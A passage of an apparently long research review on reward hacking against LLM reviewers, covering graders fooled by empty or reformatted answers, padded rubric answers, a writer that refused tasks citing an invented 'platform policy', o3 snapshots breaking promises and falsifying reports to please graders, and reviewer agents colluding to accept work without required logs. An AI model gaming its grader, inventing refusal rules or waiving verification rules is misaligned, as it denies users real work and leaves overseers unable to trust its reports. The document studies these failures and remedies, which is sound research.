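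Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such empty answers on a range of reviewers and five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B accepted "Thought process:" as correct at rates as high as 60 to 90%. GPT-4o accepted bare punctuation up to 35% of the time. One model trained specifically to verify answers accepted a single blank space on 66.8% of a set of mathematics problems. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current reviewers. The more lasting finding is that the reviewers made these errors even though they had the right answer and only had to compare the response with it.

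The repair was simple. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by another model, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples for a new 7-billion-parameter reviewer. Its false-positive rate was close to zero on all ten empty answers, including the punctuation, which the added examples did not cover. But the researchers already knew about these weaknesses, and a writer trained against the new reviewer would be rewarded for finding others.

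*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes another accident, in which the answers grew longer instead of shorter. The project tested four models with four mixtures of rewards, for 16 training runs in total. In one run, Qwen3-4B, a small model, trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o comparing its answers to the reference answers. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then the model's score on SimpleQA, a set of questions it had never trained on, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. GPT-4o graded both sets, so keeping SimpleQA out of training did not protect its scores from reward hacking.

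The model had not learned any more facts. At the end of training, Su searched the responses to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions for the reference answer or its main words. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% before training. (The post's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the "correct" responses, but its table shows that it is a share of all responses. The share among the "correct" ones was about 15%.) Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

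Training had changed the layout of the model's answers. They now had headings, bold type, bullet points and sections titled "Key context", whose contents the model often made up. To test whether layout alone could sway the reviewer, Su told GPT-4o to reformat other models' answers without changing their content. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the untrained model's score rose to 20%, while the trained model's fell from 31.3% to 30%, perhaps because its answers already had the layout that worked best. The reformatting models might also have added some correct facts, and Su doesn't report checking for that.

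Su later switched to a five-line grading prompt and has not seen the problem since. That is encouraging, but the problem was rare to begin with. Four of the 16 runs used only mathematics problems, so it appeared in one of the 12 runs that trained on GPT-4o's grades for factual answers. If one run in 12 goes wrong by chance, 20 clean runs in a row will still happen about 18% of the time. A team that tests its training set-up once and sees no gaming has learned less than it might think. (Whether anyone can predict which weakness a writer will find is a question about detection.)

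### Wrong answers that look right

Formatting tricks are fairly easy to spot by reading the answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a kind of gaming that is harder to see. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems and then reviewed its own answers without access to the correct ones. The model was then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to prefer the ones it had accepted, a method called direct preference optimisation. Its mechanics differ from GRPO's, but it also rewards whatever passes review.

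After two rounds, the reviewer's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Zhou kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning, to see what happens when a writer has a lot of room for error. When the reward was based on the correct answers instead, with everything else unchanged, the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not grow, so training on the reviewer's scores caused the gap to widen.

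The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes. Models that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the writer's wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate on them rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's from 76% to 92%. The rate for Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of the reviewer, rose from 57% to 77%. Even a panel that passed an answer only when three model families all agreed accepted more than half of the wrong ones. A writer can thus learn to make errors that convince LLMs other than the one that trained it.

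Zhou also works out how large the gap can get. The pass rate is made up of right answers that the reviewer accepts and wrong answers that it accepts, which gives

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, because the worst a reviewer can do is accept every wrong answer. With accuracy at 0.21 before training, the gap could be at most 0.79, and it reached 0.74. When the same model could reason step by step, its accuracy was 0.84, so the gap could be at most 0.16, and it was only 0.09. A writer that is nearly always right has little to gain from gaming the reviewer. The danger is greatest on tasks at the edge of the writer's ability, which are also the ones people most want training to improve.

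The reviewer, Qwen3-4B, was capable of doing better, since it solves about 93% of these problems when it reasons through them without seeing anyone's answer. When it was told to recompute each answer and reject any it was unsure of, its false-positive rate was still 71.9%. The rate fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even with the writer's answer still in view. Zhou concludes that a proposed answer anchors the reviewer, so that it judges whether the answer looks plausible.

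Zhou then used a stricter version of this check as the training reward. The reviewer solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer and passed only exact matches. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented gaming, but the writer's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat. The check also needs a reviewer that can do the task. On programming problems, writing its own solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter reviewer but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse, because the smaller model's solutions were mostly wrong. Software must also be able to match the answers, which it can't do with a 900-word article. The magazine's reviewer could list the figures that the documents support before it reads the draft, but these experiments didn't test anything like that.

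Chance affected the outcome here too. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and reviewer, three of five runs ended in gaming.

### A stronger reviewer and an incomplete rubric

Teams often use a small, cheap reviewer in training because it has to grade so many answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this choice in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter writer on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reviewer decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The reviewer was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not affect training.

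Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

The researchers wanted to know how much of the writer's learning was real. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training reviewer had begun to credit since the previous check and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. If the reviewer newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 40 of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion doesn't count as rejected if even one panel model approves it, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

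With GPT-4o-mini as the reviewer, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the gains this reviewer credited were not gains by the panel's standard. With GPT-OSS-120B as the reviewer, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

Part of the rise may come from noise in the reviewer rather than gaming. A noisy reviewer's verdicts on some criteria change at every check, and as real learning slows, these random changes make up a larger share of the new credits. But other results point to a real loss of quality. The panel's scores levelled off while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the writer trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The writer trained against GPT-OSS-120B was still improving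 when training ended.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but the two reviewers made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. In just over a third of the 53,447 cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In another third, the reviewer credited something the answer only implied or left out. The rest were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that never made the required point. This gives the magazine a reason to split "the opening must answer the question and give a temperature range" into two criteria, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether splitting helps.

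A second problem lay in the rubrics, and better reviewing did not solve it. For the medical run with the stronger reviewer, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained writer on 85.8% of the questions, but without it, the same three models preferred the untrained writer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' scores by about one point for completeness but lowered them by almost three for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

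The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Roughly 90% of the weight went to things that an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to things that it should avoid. A writer can gain points by adding material, and a false statement that no criterion mentions doesn't lower its score. It's easy to list what a good answer includes but impossible to list every way it could be wrong or tedious. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since the researchers didn't retrain the writer with differently weighted rubrics. The judges without a rubric were also LLMs.

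A stronger reviewer cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But in all four main runs, judges without a rubric preferred the writer as it was before training.

### Reviewers that reason before they score

A team can also strengthen a reviewer by letting it reason at length before it gives a score. Liu and colleagues compared such reviewers with ones that gave a score straight away. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human judges with a large model, in this case GPT-OSS-120B. Its scores served as training data for smaller reviewers and as the supposed ground truth for the writers.

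Every writer trained against a reviewer that didn't reason ended up gaming it. Many received the reviewer's top score of 9 while GPT-OSS-120B rated them lower and lower. Increasing the reviewer's size from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Giving the reviewer a detailed rubric for each prompt didn't prevent it either, and neither did penalising the writer for moving too far from its original behaviour.

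When writers were trained against reasoning reviewers, their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. This counted as a success by the usual standard of such experiments, but the researchers then read the answers as well.

One writer, based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, stopped doing what users asked. When asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, it refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing text. It then added a line that appeared to mark the end of its response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy banning this kind of essay. The researchers checked 100 of its answers by hand and found the same strategy in all of them. The reviewer, GPT-OSS-120B, kept giving high scores, even though its prompt already warned against such tricks and the researchers then tried several more warnings.

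The trick also worked on a reviewer that the writer had not been trained against. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The writer won about 90% of these comparisons, which put it above Gemini 2.5, but only 39% on the benchmark's harder prompts. Another version, trained with a reviewer that compared pairs of answers, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3. Its answers included made-up extra requirements that they happened to meet, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own. Writers built on two other base models did not do as well on the benchmark.

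So the writer still gamed the reasoning reviewers. They stopped it from settling for tricks that worked only on the training reviewer, but with enough training it found one that also worked on GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. The trick may have worked on both models partly because the training reviewers had learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. Reasoning reviewers without that imitation stage led to the familiar pattern of high scores from the reviewer and low ones from GPT-OSS-120B. The more closely a reviewer copies the model that later checks the results, the more likely the two are to share blind spots. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

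Testing reviewers on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed any of this. A 14-billion-parameter reviewer that didn't reason agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter reviewer that did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet training against them produced completely different writers. The same caution applies to any study that uses LLMs as ground truth, including the one by Mahmoud and colleagues, although their panel at least combined models from three companies.

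### Known answers for one prompt in a hundred

If a writer can fool any LLM that scores it, training needs some ground truth. Rentschler and Roberts tested how much. They trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics with the model reviewing its own answers. The reward was the log probability that the model would output "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the correct answers.

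With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model's solutions filled with empty assurances that logic allowed no other answer, or repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the scores of four different models led to the same collapse.

The researchers then showed the reviewer the correct answer for a random share of the prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

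The logarithm in the reward may explain how so few prompts could have such an effect. Suppose an empty phrase raises the reviewer's probability of saying "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99. The reward rises by only about 0.1. When the reviewer has the correct answer, it might give a right solution a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01, a difference of 4.6 in reward. One such prompt then counts almost as much as 50 of the others. These probabilities are invented, and a pass-or-fail reward would not produce the same imbalance.

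This result is hopeful for a team that can afford a few expert checks but not thousands. An editor at the magazine, for example, could verify one training article in a hundred. But the result comes from a single set of problems with whole-number answers, and a known answer helps only if the reviewer uses it. The reviewers in Zhao's and Su's accidents had the reference answer for every prompt and still passed worthless responses. Where code can compare the writer's answer with the known one directly, that is safer than giving the known answer to an LLM.

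### Making sharp gains less attractive

Another remedy changes the training method rather than the reviewer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that gaming often depends on sharp peaks in the reward. If a few stray brackets turn a failing answer into a passing one, two nearly identical answers get very different scores, and at least one score is probably wrong. A score that changes gradually between similar answers is more likely to reflect quality.

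The gradient tells the software which way to change the writer's weights and how steeply the reward will rise if it does. Gradient regularisation subtracts a penalty for steepness, so training maximises

expected reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers the writer away from narrow peaks and towards broad plateaus. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the software computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly, computes it again and compares the two. In one set-up this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes more than seven seconds.

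The researchers tested gradient regularisation on grade-school mathematics with a small LLM reviewer that could see the correct answer. The writer had 1.5 billion parameters and began with an accuracy of 37.5%. Ordinary training against the reviewer reduced this to 1.9%. In similar runs with a smaller writer, the answers filled up with surplus brackets and made-up formatting tags. The larger writer reached 55.5% with the older remedy, a Kullback–Leibler penalty that keeps the writer close to its original behaviour, and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

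A fixed rule that checked the final answer did better than any of these, at 72.9% without regularisation and 75.7% with it. The method therefore recovered most, but not all, of the performance lost by using the LLM reviewer. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter writer come from only one run per method. The Kullback–Leibler penalty's success here appears to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that it did not prevent gaming, but their tasks were very different and had no correct answers.

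Ackermann and colleagues admit that their mathematical argument assumes outputs that vary smoothly, which text doesn't, and that gradient regularisation could favour a plateau where the reviewer is consistently wrong. The second limit may matter a lot in practice. If a reviewer gives a little more credit for each extra paragraph, its scores have no sharp peak for the method to avoid. The padded answers that Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics encouraged look like this kind of gaming, and nothing in the theory suggests that gradient regularisation would prevent it.

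### From one trick to a general habit

A writer might learn a particular trick, such as adding headings, or it might learn a broader habit of working out what the reviewer rewards and providing it. A team can stop a trick by fixing the reviewer, but a writer with the broader habit would adapt to the fix.

A model that has learned to help users and one that has learned to please its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work, so it is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour which of these a model has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and style guides. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader favours one way of writing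 a piece of Python code and users favour another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy writes code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader over the users.

The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that everyone else shared it.

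The team applied the test to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to raise capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed much less across snapshots when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, so the later snapshots had probably not just become better at absorbing documents.

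In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish its task. Some copies had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had read the reverse. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. A similar difference appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

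These results come from one training run of one model, and the increase was clear on some coding tasks and uncertain on others. The researchers also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a team that tried it on a new model and found nothing could not be sure how to interpret that result.

The best evidence that learning a specific cheat can go along with a broader habit of catering to the grader comes from two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues' documents did not mention test files, but on short Python tasks the cheating version of GPT-OSS-120B shifted its coding style towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the cheating version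 shifted by 15 points and the original by 2. The rewards in Redwood's training came from automated tests, not from an LLM's verdicts, so it is not yet known whether learning to game an LLM reviewer has the same effect.

If a writer learns its reviewer's preferences, fixing the reviewer and retraining the writer may help less than it seems to. Højmark and colleagues worry that such training could teach a model only that the grader's preferences have changed. The writer would then stop using hollow citations because it predicts that the reviewer will check them, and it might use them again wherever it predicts no check.

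## Can the reviewer itself learn to give verdicts without checking?

A reviewer can also raise its own score by giving verdicts without checking the work, if those verdicts are right often enough. The magazine's imaginary reviewer that always answered "pass" agreed with past editors on nine articles in ten. In training runs, researchers have seen real reviewers drift towards approving everything, rejecting everything or giving everything a middling score, depending on which verdicts earned the most reward.

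### Verdicts that pay without reading

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, used reinforcement learning to train a reviewer of mathematics solutions. The reviewer wrote a critique ending in "True" or "False" and earned the reward if that verdict was right. In one experiment, about 75% of the solutions were wrong. The reviewer soon tended to answer "False" every time, which earns about three-quarters of the available reward without any checking.

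Training strengthens the reviewer's tendency to answer "False" on wrong solutions and "True" on right ones. With three times as many wrong solutions, the reviewer learns to answer "False" whatever its critique contains. The researchers then used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and the problem went away. Always giving the same answer now earned only half the reward, so the reviewer could do better only by making its verdict depend on the solution. The magazine's archive has the opposite imbalance, with far more good articles than bad, so the magazine would need to find or make many more bad ones before training a reviewer on it.

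A reviewer that scores on a scale can take a different shortcut by giving everything a middling score. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained one model both to write code and to review it. As reviewer, it read two solutions to a problem and scored each from 1 to 10, which software converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Tests showed whether each solution worked (1) or not (0). If the reward is one minus the distance between score and truth, a reviewer that always gives 0.5 gets half the maximum reward whether or not the solution works. Singh and colleagues report that reviewers learn to do this, so they gave no reward for a score more than 0.2 from the truth, which means a score of 0.5 gets none.

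With this repair, a reviewer that can't tell whether the code works does better by guessing 0 or 1 than by admitting doubt. That hardly matters in training, but people running a review gate might want it to send doubtful drafts to an editor, and a reviewer trained this way may seldom express doubt.

Singh and colleagues also describe a failure in which the writer's work gets worse because bad work is easy to judge. If the reviewer trains on pairs in which both solutions are broken, the writer may start to submit empty or obviously wrong code. The reviewer correctly scores this code near zero and earns a high reward. Since one model plays both parts, that reward updates the same weights that produced the code. The researchers prevented this by training the reviewer only on pairs with at least one working solution.

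### When approval raises the model's own reward

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model's own verdicts determine its reward for writing. They trained Command R7B, a small model, on instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points and mentioning Paris. Acting as reviewer, the model answered a yes-or-no question about each requirement, and the reward depended on the share of yeses. For ground truth, they used IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements ordinary code can check.

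When the writer and reviewer shared weights and nothing else stabilized the reviewer, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" and give two causes. First, a model tends to overrate the answers that are easiest for it to write. Second, a change to the shared weights can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the reviewer more lenient, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

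Another of their runs helps separate these causes. Its reviewer was a fixed copy of the starting model, and after 200 steps the writer scored 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. The copy presumably had the same blind spots, but it could not become more lenient. It was also too weak a reviewer to teach the writer anything. The two runs differ in length, so the comparison is only rough.

To stabilise the shared model, Dash and colleagues trained it to review examples with known labels, along with recent answers it had labelled by voting repeatedly. They also penalised yes votes on answers that had failed overall. A strong penalty worked less well than a mild one, perhaps because it also discouraged deserved approval. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, three points above the start. With GPT-OSS-120B as a separate reviewer, the writer reached 84.0% after 200 steps. Sharing weights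 avoids running a second model, but in these experiments it lost most of the improvement from training.

### When following the rule costs points

A reviewer can also stop checking during a single long job, with no change to its weights, if feedback on its past verdicts discourages checking. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a game that shows how this can happen. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang) had introduced the game earlier that year.

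Two models play ten rounds and remember the earlier ones. In each round, both do a task, such as analysing code or extracting records, and then review each other's work. Under the rules, a reviewer may accept work only after receiving the complete log of how the other model did it. But a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and the models can send each other only about 1,000. The complete log never arrives, so a reviewer that follows the rules must always reject the work.

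This rule does not affect the scoring. A reviewer earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the work was correct, and the work is correct 87% of the time. Accepting all work without seeing it therefore earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict, while obeying the rule earns 1.3. In most rounds, a reviewer that obeys the rule receives feedback that its verdict was wrong.

The magazine could set up the same conflict by accident. Suppose it tells its reviewer to pass an article only if the cited pages are attached, then scores the reviewer on whether its verdicts match the articles' accuracy. Most articles are accurate, so the reviewer usually loses points when it rejects one for missing pages.

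An obvious remedy is a heavier penalty for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues calculate how heavy it must be on a simpler scale, where a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Accepting bad work costs a further λ points. If p is the share of work that is correct, the average rewards without evidence are

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

and rejecting pays more once

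λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

With p at 0.87, the penalty must exceed 11.4. In 100 reviews, a reviewer that rejects everything scores two points less than one that accepts everything on each of the 87 good pieces, a loss of 174 points. To make this up, it must gain 13.4 points on each of the 13 bad pieces. The ordinary scoring already provides two of those points, so the penalty must supply the other 11.4. On the game's scale, that is a penalty of about 57 points for each bad piece accepted.

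The required penalty grows as the writer improves, because there are more good pieces to lose points on and fewer bad ones to win them back. It is 1 when 60% of the work is correct, 36 at 95% and 196 at 99%. A penalty that works when a team launches its gate may therefore be too small a year later. A huge penalty also causes trouble in training, because rare mistakes then dominate what the reviewer learns.

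When 99% of the work is correct, a reviewer that accepts everything still misses the 1% it is there to catch. The error rate may also rise once the writer can pass with careless work. Accepting work without checking it may be sensible when the stakes are low and the writer's accuracy is stable.

### How the rule wears away

Shi and colleagues ran the game with ten models. Luo and colleagues report that in 93.6% of the interactions, the two reviewers at some point accepted each other's work without the log. Researchers call this collusion, though it doesn't require any agreement between the models.

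When Luo and colleagues ran the game with Qwen3.6-27B, no reviewer accepted work without the log in the first round, but every one of them had done so by the sixth. The change is visible in the private notes that each model writes after a round. One reviewer, told that its rejection had been wrong, resolved to accept answers that matched its own findings "rather than demanding the raw log which is impossible to transmit", and it accepted in the next round.

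In the records that Shi and colleagues published, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 reviewers wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. When a reviewer that was still rejecting work wrote such a note, its next verdict was "accept" 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, those rates were 97.2% and 0%. An LLM decided which notes relaxed the rule, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

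Incentives alone don't explain how often reviewers accept work without checking, because models with similar incentives behaved very differently. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, pairs of Gemini 3.7 Flash models accepted each other's work without the log in 85% of rounds, while pairs of Gemma 4 31B models did so in only 14%. Gemma's work was correct slightly more often (86% against 83.5%), so its reviewers would have been rewarded at least as well for accepting blindly.

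Removing the incentive often doesn't end the habit once it has formed. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, ran a version of the game with three models, saved each pair of reviewers' history after the second round in which both accepted, and then resumed the game with one thing changed. When the models were told that rewards had stopped, both reviewers still accepted in 56% of rounds with GPT-6 Luna, 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

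Cahyono also tried deducting 10 points, without explanation, for every acceptance that lacked the complete log. The reviewer then had nothing to gain from an unverified acceptance, which earned at most zero points, while a rejection earned at least zero. The pairs still accepted in 66%, 100% and 98% of rounds, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Adding a message that named the violation cut GPT-6 Luna's rate to 19%, but the other two models' rates stayed above 80%. Each model contributed only 15 histories. The tests also lasted only four rounds, and a longer run of losses might have had more effect.

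Deleting the private notes at this stage had little effect, which suggests that the notes matter more for starting the habit than for keeping it. Erasing both models' whole memory ended the habit, which is one argument for giving reviewers a fresh context. The habit also ended when Cahyono removed the message limit so that the logs could get through. The reviewers then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work with planted faults, so they could still check work once they had the logs. A team whose reviewer waives a rule should therefore first find out whether the reviewer can get the evidence the rule requires.

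### Scoring the evidence behind a verdict

Luo and colleagues' own remedy, PROVE, changes the reviewer's training reward so that it depends first on whether the complete log arrived.

| What the reviewer had | Reward for accepting | Reward for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, correct work | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, faulty work | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting always earns more than accepting, however good the writer is, so no penalty needs adjusting as the writer improves. Rejecting everything still isn't the best policy, because a rejection without the log earns nothing, while a correct verdict based on the log earns a point.

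The software uses a fixed rule to check whether the log arrived. It cuts the log into 50-character pieces, and at least 99% of them must appear exactly in the messages.

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six rounds each. During the interactions, the models still received the old feedback that their rejections were wrong. Only the training reward changed, and each note now received the same reward as the next verdict. The models were also rewarded for doing their own tasks correctly, since the same weights did both the tasks and the reviewing. Without this reward, task success was 80.8% after four updates, compared with 85.8% for the untrained model and 86.7% with the reward.

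On ten held-out task sequences, the share of rounds in which both reviewers accepted without the log fell from 65.0% before training to 1.0% after. Task success went from 87.0% to 86.5%, which is not a detectable loss, although the margin of error allows a drop of about five points. The trained reviewers were still told that most of their rejections were wrong, but they wrote notes relaxing the rule less often. When they did write one, they accepted without the log in the next round 9% of the time, down from 72%.

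The behaviour also persisted when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit. When they paired a trained reviewer with an untrained one, the trained reviewer accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the untrained one did so in 69%. A team may therefore be able to train one reviewer without retraining every model that reviewer works with.

The evidence reward removes the incentive to accept work without the log, but a reviewer can still receive the log and not read it. In the top two rows of the table, the reward again depends on whether the verdict matches the quality of the work. A reviewer that accepts everything as soon as the log arrives, without reading it, earns 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 points per verdict, compared with 1 for a perfect reviewer, so much of the incentive to accept without studying the log remains.

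Across all the test rounds, the share of faulty work that reviewers rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4% with training, but much of that rise came from rounds in which the log could not arrive and the rule required reviewers to reject everything. The published averages imply that when the log could be sent, trained reviewers still accepted a little over half of the faulty work, compared with about 70% before training. Reviewers accepted some of that work without a complete log, so not every acceptance shows careless reading.

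Another limit is that Luo and colleagues trained only one model in one environment. Their method suits a rule such as "approve the code only after the tests pass", but they say it doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess. The magazine's software could confirm that the reviewer opened every cited page before passing an article, but a string check can't show that it considered whether a lay reader would follow the text.

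### Objections to work with nothing wrong

A reviewer that people expect to find faults may report faults that don't exist. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) reported that models rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked them to explain their objections and supply a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and short programs. The reviewers rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when asked to explain it and 16.0% when also asked for a fix. The longest prompt barely improved detection, as reviewers missed 0.8% of buggy programs with it and 1.0% with the shortest.

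Many of these objections turned out to be right. The original study's software had never run the tests for one of its three sets of programs, because the code defined the checks without calling them. Farrag replaced or repaired the tests, then looked more closely at the supposedly correct programs that reviewers had still rejected. Another 39 had real defects, and a reviewer had named the defect in 29 of them. With corrected labels, the reviewers wrongly rejected 3.7% of programs when giving only a verdict and 5.9% when also giving an explanation and a fix. These figures may be slightly low because Farrag searched hardest among rejected programs, so programs with defects that no reviewer noticed could still be labelled correct.

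Training a reviewer to stop inventing faults will also penalize it for finding real faults if the people who wrote the labels missed them.

False objections do the most harm when software acts on them automatically. After Farrag removed the programs later found to be defective, 35 of the 121 fixes that reviewers proposed for correct programs either failed the tests or didn't run. A writer that applied those 35 fixes in a retry loop would have broken working code. When reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, their fixes passed the tests 93.1% of the time. Farrag estimates that in 100 submissions with 10 buggy programs, asking for explanations and fixes adds about two false alarms and yields about nine fixes that pass. That seems worthwhile if a person reads the objections or the software tests each fix before applying it.

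Developers are less receptive to objections from working tools. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular code-review tool, together with developers' replies. The developers rejected 56.3% of the comments. The breakdown implies that they rejected about 30% of all the comments as invalid, a category that covers false alarms, redundant suggestions and requests outside the scope of the change. Most of the other rejections reflected differences over intent or coding practice, so the reviewer had not necessarily invented a problem. Only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments in these projects received a reply, and people may be more likely to reply when they disagree. The data also end in September 2025, so they are weak evidence about the latest reviewers.

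Filtering out bad objections with another model is hard. In *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a code change, the surrounding project and one review comment, and asked whether the comment's technical claims were correct. GLM-5.3, the best of the models without special training, caught 20.8% of the invalid comments. GPT-5.5 caught 9.2%, and its overall accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 63.8% for a program that called every comment valid. Even a model that the researchers trained to search the project for evidence caught only 37.7% of the invalid comments.

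The benchmark measures only how readily models accept a false objection they are given. It can't show how often reviewers invent objections, because the researchers made 370 of its 435 invalid comments by altering valid ones, for example by reversing a claim or attaching a comment to the wrong part of the code.

Training on verdicts alone can also leave a reviewer free to invent its reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a reviewer to score mathematical proofs and rewarded it for coming close to an expert's score. The reviewer could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and listing faults that did not exist, so they trained a second model, using experts' ratings of reviews, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the reward for the score by the second model's mark, so a correct score with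 invented reasons could earn nothing.

The average quality of the reviewer's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the second model both graded this quality and supplied the training reward, so some of the gain may come from the reviewer learning what that model scores highly. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies a similar check to a reviewer of images, which must give a reason whenever it rejects one. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) ties the reward more closely to ground truth, because its second model rewards a proof reviewer for agreeing with an expert's assessment.

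## What has gone wrong in working pipelines?

Most of the gaming described so far occurred in experiments. Accounts from people who run such systems in production are fewer and rougher, but they include failures that nobody would think to design into an experiment. The most detailed is *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), written after months of running prompt optimisation in production for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review.

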